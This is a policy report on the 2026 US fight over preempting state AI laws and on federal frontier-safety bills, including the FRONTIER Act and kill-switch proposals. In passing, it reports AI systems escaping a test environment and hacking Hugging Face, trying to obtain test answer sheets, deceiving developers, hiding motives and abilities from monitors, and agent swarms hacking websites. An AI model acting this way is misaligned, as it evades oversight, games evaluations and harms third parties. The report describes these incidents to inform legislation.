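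The broadband threat applied only to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the program that the Senate had fought over in June 2025. These funds are the money left over after states have paid for building networks. About $20 billion was waiting for new guidance in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, who runs the Commerce Department agency in charge of the program, told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer".

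It had still not come on 30 September, when a group of senators that included the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana pressed the department to release it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay hurt states whether or not they had AI laws. No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. California, which has passed many AI laws, accepted $1.4 billion from the program in November. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, a CalMatters article by Khari Johnson (2026), described a dispute over the conditions, but it concerned the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic.

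A condition about AI laws would have been hard to defend in court. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must state the conditions on a grant clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to, and the 2021 statute that created BEAD does not mention AI laws. The Court has also held that conditions must relate to the purpose of the grant, which is probably why the order told the Commerce Department to describe how differing AI laws threaten broadband networks. States could also have pointed out that the Senate had voted to remove a similar condition five months before Trump signed the order, though courts are wary of reading much into a bill that failed.

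The order also directed every agency to consider whether it could withhold other discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, or make those states promise not to enforce the laws while they received the money. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no sign that the administration had withheld any money, and no case has come to light since.

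### The FCC and the FTC

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in December 2025 that the agency would open the proceeding Trump had asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC does not appear to have opened it. If it did, its authority would be in question, because Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is neither a telephone company nor a broadcaster, even if people reach it over the internet. Twenty-three state attorneys general had already made this argument in response to a separate FCC inquiry. They wrote that none of their AI laws was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (the law firm Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*).

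The FTC got further than the FCC or the Commerce Department. In July 2026, almost four months late, it proposed a policy statement by a vote of 2 to 0 and asked for public comments by the end of the month. The FTC argues that a company violates the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices if it sells a chatbot as accurate and then secretly distorts its answers for ideological reasons. If a state law pushes a company to do this, the FTC reasons, the company cannot obey that law without breaking federal law, so federal law overrides it. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's act as its example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

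The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the company hides the adjustment. A company could obey the state law and tell its customers that it had adjusted the model to do so. It would then deceive nobody, and the two laws would mostly stop conflicting. The theory also depends on treating a statistical pattern as a "truthful output". If a hiring tool ranks women lower because a company hired few of them in the past, the ranking may accurately reflect the company's history and still predict poorly who would do the job well.

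The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposed policy statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI answers were accurate enough, and that the agency could not override state laws that Congress had not preempted. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the FTC was threatening companies for complying with state law, and that the government had to get preemption from Congress. A policy statement only announces how an agency intends to enforce the law, so the FTC would still have to convince a court that its reading was right.

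The FTC's example, Colorado's act, was also out of date because the state had already replaced it. The agency does not appear to have issued a final statement.

### The framework of 20 March

Section 8 of the order required Sacks and the president's science adviser to write a proposal for a federal law. The White House sent it to Congress on 20 March 2026. Axios described the four-page proposal as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

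The framework asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI, which the White House considered an interstate matter with consequences for national security. It also asked Congress to bar them from placing undue burdens on using AI for something that would be legal without it, and from penalizing a developer because somebody else used its model to break the law.

The first restriction would probably have displaced the frontier laws of California and New York, since both regulate how developers assess and manage the risks of their models. The effect on Colorado's replacement law is harder to predict. That law lets companies use AI to screen job applicants but requires them to explain the decisions, and a court would have to rule on whether that burden was undue. The third restriction resembles the protection Congress gave gun makers in 2005 against most lawsuits over crimes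 committed with their guns. Its supporters can argue that the criminal should answer for the crime. But there is a better case for giving an AI developer some responsibility, because it can often train a model to refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user who keeps making them, while a gun maker has no such control after a sale.

Under the framework, states would have kept their general laws against fraud and for the protection of consumers and children, their zoning power over data centers, and control over how their own agencies buy and use AI. These exceptions broadly match those in Section 8 of the order, except on child safety. The order had barred the drafters from proposing to preempt state *AI laws* on child safety, while the framework protected *general* child safety laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including material produced by AI. A law written specifically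 for chatbots, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, might have been preempted.

In return, the White House suggested some federal duties. AI services that children are likely to use would have to check users' ages by reasonable means and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would protect people against unauthorized AI copies of their voice or appearance, keep the cost of powering data centers out of household electricity bills, and stop federal agencies from pressuring AI companies to censor content. The White House believed that training AI on copyrighted work was legal, but wanted the courts to settle the question.

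The framework contained very little on catastrophic risk. It called for national security agencies to have the expertise to understand the most capable models, but it did not propose that developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents or submit to outside tests. It also opposed creating a new federal agency to write AI rules and recommended leaving regulation to existing agencies that know their own industries. That approach is reasonable for AI in medicine or banking, but it works less well for a danger that comes from the model itself, such as help with building a biological weapon, because no existing agency regulates AI developers for that.

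### How Congress received it

House Republican leaders, including Johnson and Scalise, promised to work with Democrats to enact the framework. A month later, House Republicans released bills on data privacy and said AI would come next. By the end of May, they had introduced no bill based on the framework.

The Democrats they needed were not persuaded. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a moderate who often works with Republicans, objected that the framework did too little to hold AI companies accountable. Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte in 2024, co-sponsored a bill to repeal Trump's order. Lieu and Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, opposed overriding the states without strong federal safeguards. None of the three is hostile to the AI industry, and their objections suggested that a preemption deal would have to include real duties for developers.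 Democrats also had a tactical reason to hold out, because AI companies badly wanted preemption and Democrats would have much less to bargain with once Congress had granted it.

Republicans disagreed about what belonged in a bill. Blackburn had published her own draft of nearly 300 pages two days before the framework. It would have overridden some state laws, but also imposed a duty of care on AI developers, repealed the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and declared that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The White House held the opposite view on copyright, and large technology companies would have fought most of the other provisions. Cruz wanted lighter rules, and in 2025 he had proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that hindered them.

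These differences were hard to settle in a single bill. Adding enough protection for children and artists to satisfy Blackburn would lose support among Republicans who mainly wanted less regulation, and leaving those protections out would repeat the mistake of 2025. Axios judged in April that congressional Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that Democrats could support. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made the first serious attempt at a compromise that summer.

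### What an administration can do without a statute

The order's most ambitious legal argument was that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have long held that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all of that pork came from other states. A state law is not invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change how they work. SB 53 treats developers in California and Texas alike, and many of the companies it covers are based in California, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail.

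The First Amendment is a more serious threat to laws that require disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. AI companies could argue that requiring them to publish their views on catastrophic risk is similar. States would answer that courts let them require factual information about a product, and that a report on how a company tested its model is closer to a safety label than to a political opinion. The companies' argument could succeed against particular provisions. But companies can make it themselves, as xAI did in Minnesota, and the Justice Department's support adds little beyond publicity and lawyers.

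The administration has probably had more influence outside the courts. In February 2026 the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed a bill by fellow Republican Doug Fiefia that would have made frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans. The bill died that session. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the approach "whack-a-mole". Such pressure matters to Republican legislators who want the president's support, but much less in California, New York and Illinois, where all three frontier laws come from, because Democrats control those legislatures.

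The order also did not stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. ABC News quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, as saying that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and that Republicans wrote some of them. The bills were narrower than earlier ones, but that shift had begun before the order, as governors vetoed or weakened broad bills that they thought would hurt the industry.

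The Illinois legislature went further than California and New York by requiring frontier developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, was not worried about the administration's threats and told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent."

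## June to August 2026: the FRONTIER Act offers federal rules in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would impose federal safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the same subject for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would displace fewer state laws, but its preemption would have no end date.

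### Trump's order of 2 June

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security until then. Afterwards senior officials talked about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to back a federal bill.

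On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to submit their newest models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. The National Security Agency leads the reviews, which test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

The order unsettled talks in the Senate. Maria Cantwell told Semafor the next day that before the order "we were willing to talk". When a reporter asked whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, she answered, "It's June." Mike Rounds, a Republican, said, "Give me a few days back here to put everything together again." Trump had signed the order privately and without notice, and it departed from the framework he had sent Congress in March, which contained very little on catastrophic risk. Senators could no longer be sure what kind of bill he would sign. They also had only a few working weeks left before an election that might give Democrats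 control.

AI companies were disappointed too, because an executive order could not preempt state laws. Sam Altman spent 3 June meeting congressional leaders of both parties to promote OpenAI's plan. It included mandatory federal review of models and what the company called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on state laws such as the one in Illinois. In 2025 OpenAI had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws.

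On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration went far beyond voluntary review and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objected that the government had improvised, using powers written for other purposes and giving the company no fair process, and he concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a law. He took no position on whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify the restriction.

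### The federal duties in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had three Republican and three Democratic backers. The first of its four titles contained the exchange over state laws. The 269-page draft also covered schools, jobs, fraud and research.

The draft took most of its safety duties from California's SB 53, along with the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It covered companies that had trained a model above that threshold and had more than $50 million in annual revenue. The heaviest duties fell on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk was nearly the same as California's (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), but the harm did not have to come from a single incident.

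The FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have had to set the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and explain how the company tests for them and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have had to cover outside assessment, protection against model theft, the response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight.

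The FRONTIER Act also followed SB 53 in requiring developers to publish a report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counted as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost about $30 million. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in to the system could sue.

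The draft's audit requirements went further than California's law. Twice a year, a private organization licensed by the Commerce Department would check whether each large developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard was loose because an auditor could accept a real chance of disaster if the benefits looked large enough, and the draft gave no method for comparing the two.

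Bullock still considered the FRONTIER Act the best federal plan for frontier AI introduced so far, mainly because it let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. Under the Illinois law, the developer picks and pays its own auditor, and the statute requires little more than competence and accepted practice, so auditors will tend to compete by being less demanding. A federal licensing office could set rules on conflicts of interest, remove bad auditors and set a minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock cited xAI, whose published framework complies with SB 53 but describes the company's precautions only in general terms.

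He found two serious weaknesses. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a grave danger that broke no law. And a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office told him it was open to fixing both.

### What the draft would have taken from the states

The preemption clause barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It applied to every AI model, although the federal duties covered only frontier models. Development meant what a developer does before release, including training and testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States kept their general laws and their power to regulate AI products after release, and injured people could still sue under common law. The Future of Privacy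 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorted the affected state laws into two groups. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because federal duties of the same kind would replace them, and listed two other California laws as preempted. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The draft would have displaced only part of SB 942 and replaced that part with voluntary standards. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting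 it. In both cases the state could no longer enforce its own version.

It was unclear how many other state laws the draft would have preempted. Bullock noted that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent to follow. If a state required chatbots to refuse requests for help with suicide, for example, it could argue that it was regulating a product on the market, which the draft allowed. The company could respond that to comply, it had to train the model differently before release. Bullock doubted that a court would limit the clause to the three frontier laws.

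The three-year preemption would have started on the day the bill became law, but large developers would have had another year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, states could not have enforced their own rules on these subjects, and the federal rules would not yet have applied. The federal duties and the office that enforced them would also have expired at the end of the three years, so frameworks and audits would have been mandatory for about two years at most. The state laws would probably then have become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

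Trahan's office defended the time limit as a way to force Congress to keep working on AI. Both sides would have had a reason to return to negotiations, because at the deadline companies would lose preemption and safety advocates would lose the federal rules. But if Congress had failed to agree by then, the country would have fallen back on the state laws of 2026, however much the technology had changed.

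### Support and opposition

The sponsors presented the draft as a compromise that could survive a change of government, arguing in a joint article that AI policy would last only if "it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, also considered a bipartisan compromise essential (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The day before the release, Speaker Johnson told reporters he was "very optimistic" (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, 2026). But he did not promise a vote, and Bullock judged that neither sponsor had their party leaders' backing.

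Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock similarly thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He thought most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral if it displaced only state laws that had a federal replacement.

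Trahan's office replied that the states would keep a real role. Their attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is only partly right, because that act lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution, while the draft would have stopped them from setting stricter rules for AI development.

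Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed, and she had met strong resistance over it. Semafor reported that a broad group of Democrats wanted to leave the subject until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. Ted Lieu argued that the states would have to provide protection until Congress acted. Trahan answered that if Congress did nothing, a few powerful companies would set the rules. That is a good argument for federal duties but a weaker one for preemption, since Congress could impose the same duties and leave the state laws in place. The main argument for preemption was that Republicans would not vote for the duties without it.

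The draft also disappointed people who wanted broader preemption. The White House had asked Congress in March to limit state rules on the use of AI, and to stop states from penalizing developers when other people misused their models. The draft did neither, and its preemption would have lasted only three years, after which companies might have faced the state laws again. Some Republicans had the opposite complaint. Josh Hawley of Missouri did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. By mid-June, industry, civil society and labor groups had all come out against the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

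### The July bill

The six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It turned the frontier safety part of the draft into a separate bill and left out the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also changed much of what remained:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
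| Very large developer | No such category | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Audits | Licensed organization reviews large developers twice a year | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
| Audit reports | Go to the government | Developers must also publish redacted versions |
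| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No provision |
| Office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year | New under secretary of commerce, with no funding authorized |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
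| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The new size tests are based on how much companies spend on AI. A laboratory with $2 billion in spending and very little revenue would have avoided the draft's main duties, but it counts as large under the bill. Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the Republican sponsors, said this confined the rules to a "handful of companies" and spared startups. But the lowest tier no longer has a revenue test, so anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report with it and disclose safety incidents. The under secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

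The sponsors also rewrote the key definitions. Catastrophic risk now includes help with cyber weapons, but the harm must come from a single incident to which the model materially contributed, and information already public does not count. The draft had treated any failure of a model's safety measures as a critical safety incident. The bill replaces that category with actual catastrophic harm and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It still counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The hack of Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53, would probably have qualified. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, argued for the bill by citing a similar case from that week, in which a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment.

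The framework no longer has to explain how a company manages the risks of using its own models internally. But large developers must send the government a summary of those risks, normally every three months, and very large developers' licensed assessors must examine the risks. The bill also requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Setting them was optional in the draft. As in New York, large developers must register and disclose their main owners.

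The bill weakened audit requirements for all but the biggest companies. A large developer can hire any competent auditor with no financial ties to it, a standard worded much like the one in the Illinois law that Bullock had criticized as too vague. Only very large developers need a licensed assessor. They must respond to the assessor's recommendations within 14 days, and the assessor then reports whether the response is adequate. The bill still does not clearly require them to follow the recommendations.

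The emergency power is the biggest addition, and the Fable episode probably explains it. The commerce secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The company can demand a hearing where the government must justify the order, and can later challenge a final order in federal court. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

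This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the Fable ban, though an administration could still claim another reason for an export control. The power also depends heavily on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bullock had noted in his article on the draft that Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

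### A narrower preemption without an end date

The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reporting of safety incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. California's laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive, since they aren't about catastrophic risk. The bill also expressly protects state laws that shield minors from AI, even if those laws apply only to AI.

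This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had asked for, but the ban on state incident reporting is broader than the federal reporting duty. The ban covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only serious incidents involving frontier models. For example, a state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report a security breach, and federal law would not require it either.

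The wording could also cause trouble for companies. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its duties are not "new". The sponsors plainly meant to displace them, but a court would start with the text. The bill also doesn't address state laws that set a minimum level of safety. The June draft would have blocked state bans on releasing dangerous models, such as the ban in New York's original RAISE Act. Under the July bill, a state could arguably pass such a ban, and a developer would then have to persuade a court that it conflicted with the federal system.

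With the time limit removed, developers would get lasting relief from the state frontier laws, and the federal duties would no longer expire. But the states would lose their laws on the day the bill took effect, while large developers would still have a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits. The licensed assessments would start later still, up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first organization able to do them. If the department never licensed one, the assessments would never begin, but the state laws would remain preempted. The sponsors had also given up their argument that an expiry date would keep Congress engaged.

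Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the draft and "that process worked". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but thought Congress needed something that could pass before the end of the year. The sponsors' statements are in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

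House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action.

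## 1 to 28 September 2026: pressure on Congress to act, and why no bill moved

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when Congress returned from its August recess in mid-September. By then the public knew that AI systems had broken into outside computers, and some of the industry's chief executives were asking for a slowdown. Neither chamber voted on an AI safety bill before the accord.

### Warnings from inside the industry

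Lawmakers had known about the Hugging Face hack since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had been trying to get the answer sheets for a test, according to Semafor. By September they were also worried about groups of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" and asked for a vote on their bill to test advanced models, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

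In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The warning jolted some lawmakers, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. OpenAI urged Congress to pass a safety law, even an imperfect one, before it adjourned.

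On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed the same day and that Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation in this way.

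The essay probably strengthened the case for a law more than the incidents did. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to competitors, so even executives who want to slow down have a reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone.

### How the leaders answered

Speaker Johnson responded the next morning in two television interviews. He opposed a pause in AI development and argued that companies were responsible for making their products safe, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. On 15 September he told reporters that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said that companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China if the government ordered a pause. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these remarks and most of the Senate leaders' responses that day.

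Johnson's point about China is an argument against a pause, which most of the bills before Congress would not have imposed. Those bills would have required companies to test their models, report incidents or be able to shut a model down. His proposal that companies police themselves also left them facing competitors that refuse to slow down.

Trump went further than Johnson. On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Fable 5 ban in June, imposed through export controls, had shown that the government did have power over them, but such controls did not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to what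 he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Other Republicans were less dismissive. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch for AI, but he wanted companies to manage any slowdown themselves. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah opposed a pause but wanted the federal government to take "a much bigger role". Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote in 2025 to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill, rejected Trump's "hoax" label. He thought that the industry should write its own rules first and that Congress could then turn some of them into law.

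Senate Republican leaders doubted that a bill would reach a vote. John Thune was drafting one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and called it the "right approach", but on 15 September he was unsure whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that was ready for a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

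Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called on 14 September for "decisive congressional action immediately", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). The House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election, so acting immediately would have meant delaying it. Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the recess.

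In the Senate on 15 September, Maria Cantwell called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people". She has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a deal if the standard is strong. But Cruz wanted lighter rules, and Cantwell was not part of his talks with Thune and Klobuchar.

### The rival bills

The FRONTIER Act had at least four competitors by late September. The table marks the two whose terms come from press reports.

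| Proposal | Main duties for developers | Enforcing agency | Power to block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft (press reports only) | Design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Unsettled; a power for the Commerce Department was under discussion | Yes, before release; the company could challenge the decision in federal court | Would override state AI laws; extent not reported |
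| Hawley–Blumenthal | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data and the model itself on request | Energy Department | Only if the developer does not cooperate with the program | No provision |
| Lieu–Moran | Keep the ability to shut a model down; report incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Yes, but only after an incident | Overrides only open-records laws, to keep companies' reports confidential |
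| Sanders–Casar (press reports only) | Submit plans before development; build no superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes; approval needed before public release | No provision reported |

The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors. People following the talks told Gold that no other bill had a chance before 2027. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Klobuchar had promised in July that she and Thune would advance the draft "immediately" after the August recess. They do not appear to have introduced it in September.

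Most of what the public knows about the draft comes from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes that report. The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It would go further than California's SB 53, because under the draft a company could follow its own published safety plan and still break the law if the plan was careless.

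The negotiators had not agreed on who would test the models or how much power the government would have to block them. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing. Anthropic's objections put the bill on hold at one point, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to ...*. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or issue injunctions. Anthropic had reason to be wary after the Fable 5 ban, but its objections delayed a bill to restrain AI companies while its own chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

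The reports also do not make clear how many state laws the draft would override. A clause limited to catastrophic risk would mainly override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while a clause covering all AI regulation could also override state rules on chatbots or hiring tools.

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. As introduced, it would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department would test these models, partly in secret, for dangers such as deceiving their operators, escaping human control or helping a foreign enemy build weapons. A developer that did not cooperate could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

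But a developer that cooperated could release a model that had failed every test, because the bill gives the department no power to stop it. The tests are mainly meant to give Congress evidence for later rules, and the energy secretary would have to propose a permanent oversight system within 360 days. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

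Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users or shut a model down completely. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to do either, and disobeying would cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in effect during the reconsideration.

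The secretary could act if a model resisted being shut down, hid its abilities from a monitor, pursued a goal nobody intended, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face hack and the Fable 5 ban. It fits both cases imperfectly. The bill exempts anything that happens during structured testing, and the hack began in a test, though the government could argue that the test was over once the models had escaped. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the bill does not list as an incident.

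Safety groups supported the bill, and its sponsors cited a poll in which 86% of voters favored a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI systems. The main objection was that it would give the shutdown power to an administration that was feuding with Anthropic and had barred the company from federal work. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reported that critics feared officials could use the power as a political weapon. The bill provides for court review but sets no deadline for a ruling, so Congress could reduce that danger by requiring a quick hearing before a judge.

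Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed much stricter rules on 23 September. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But it would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people. Semafor reported in July that developers had already caught models hiding their motives, so the ban could apply to models already in use, depending on how the new department interpreted it.

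Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had endorsed the Lieu–Moran bill, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

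The Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills would in effect create a federal floor. States could still require more testing or stricter precautions, unless a court found that a particular state rule conflicted with the federal one. The bills therefore avoided the dispute over preemption, but they offered AI companies no relief from state laws.

### What did reach the floor

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Unlike Lieu and Moran, he would have let the company decide whether to use it. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had told Semafor that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. He saw unanimous consent as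 the only practical way to pass something soon.

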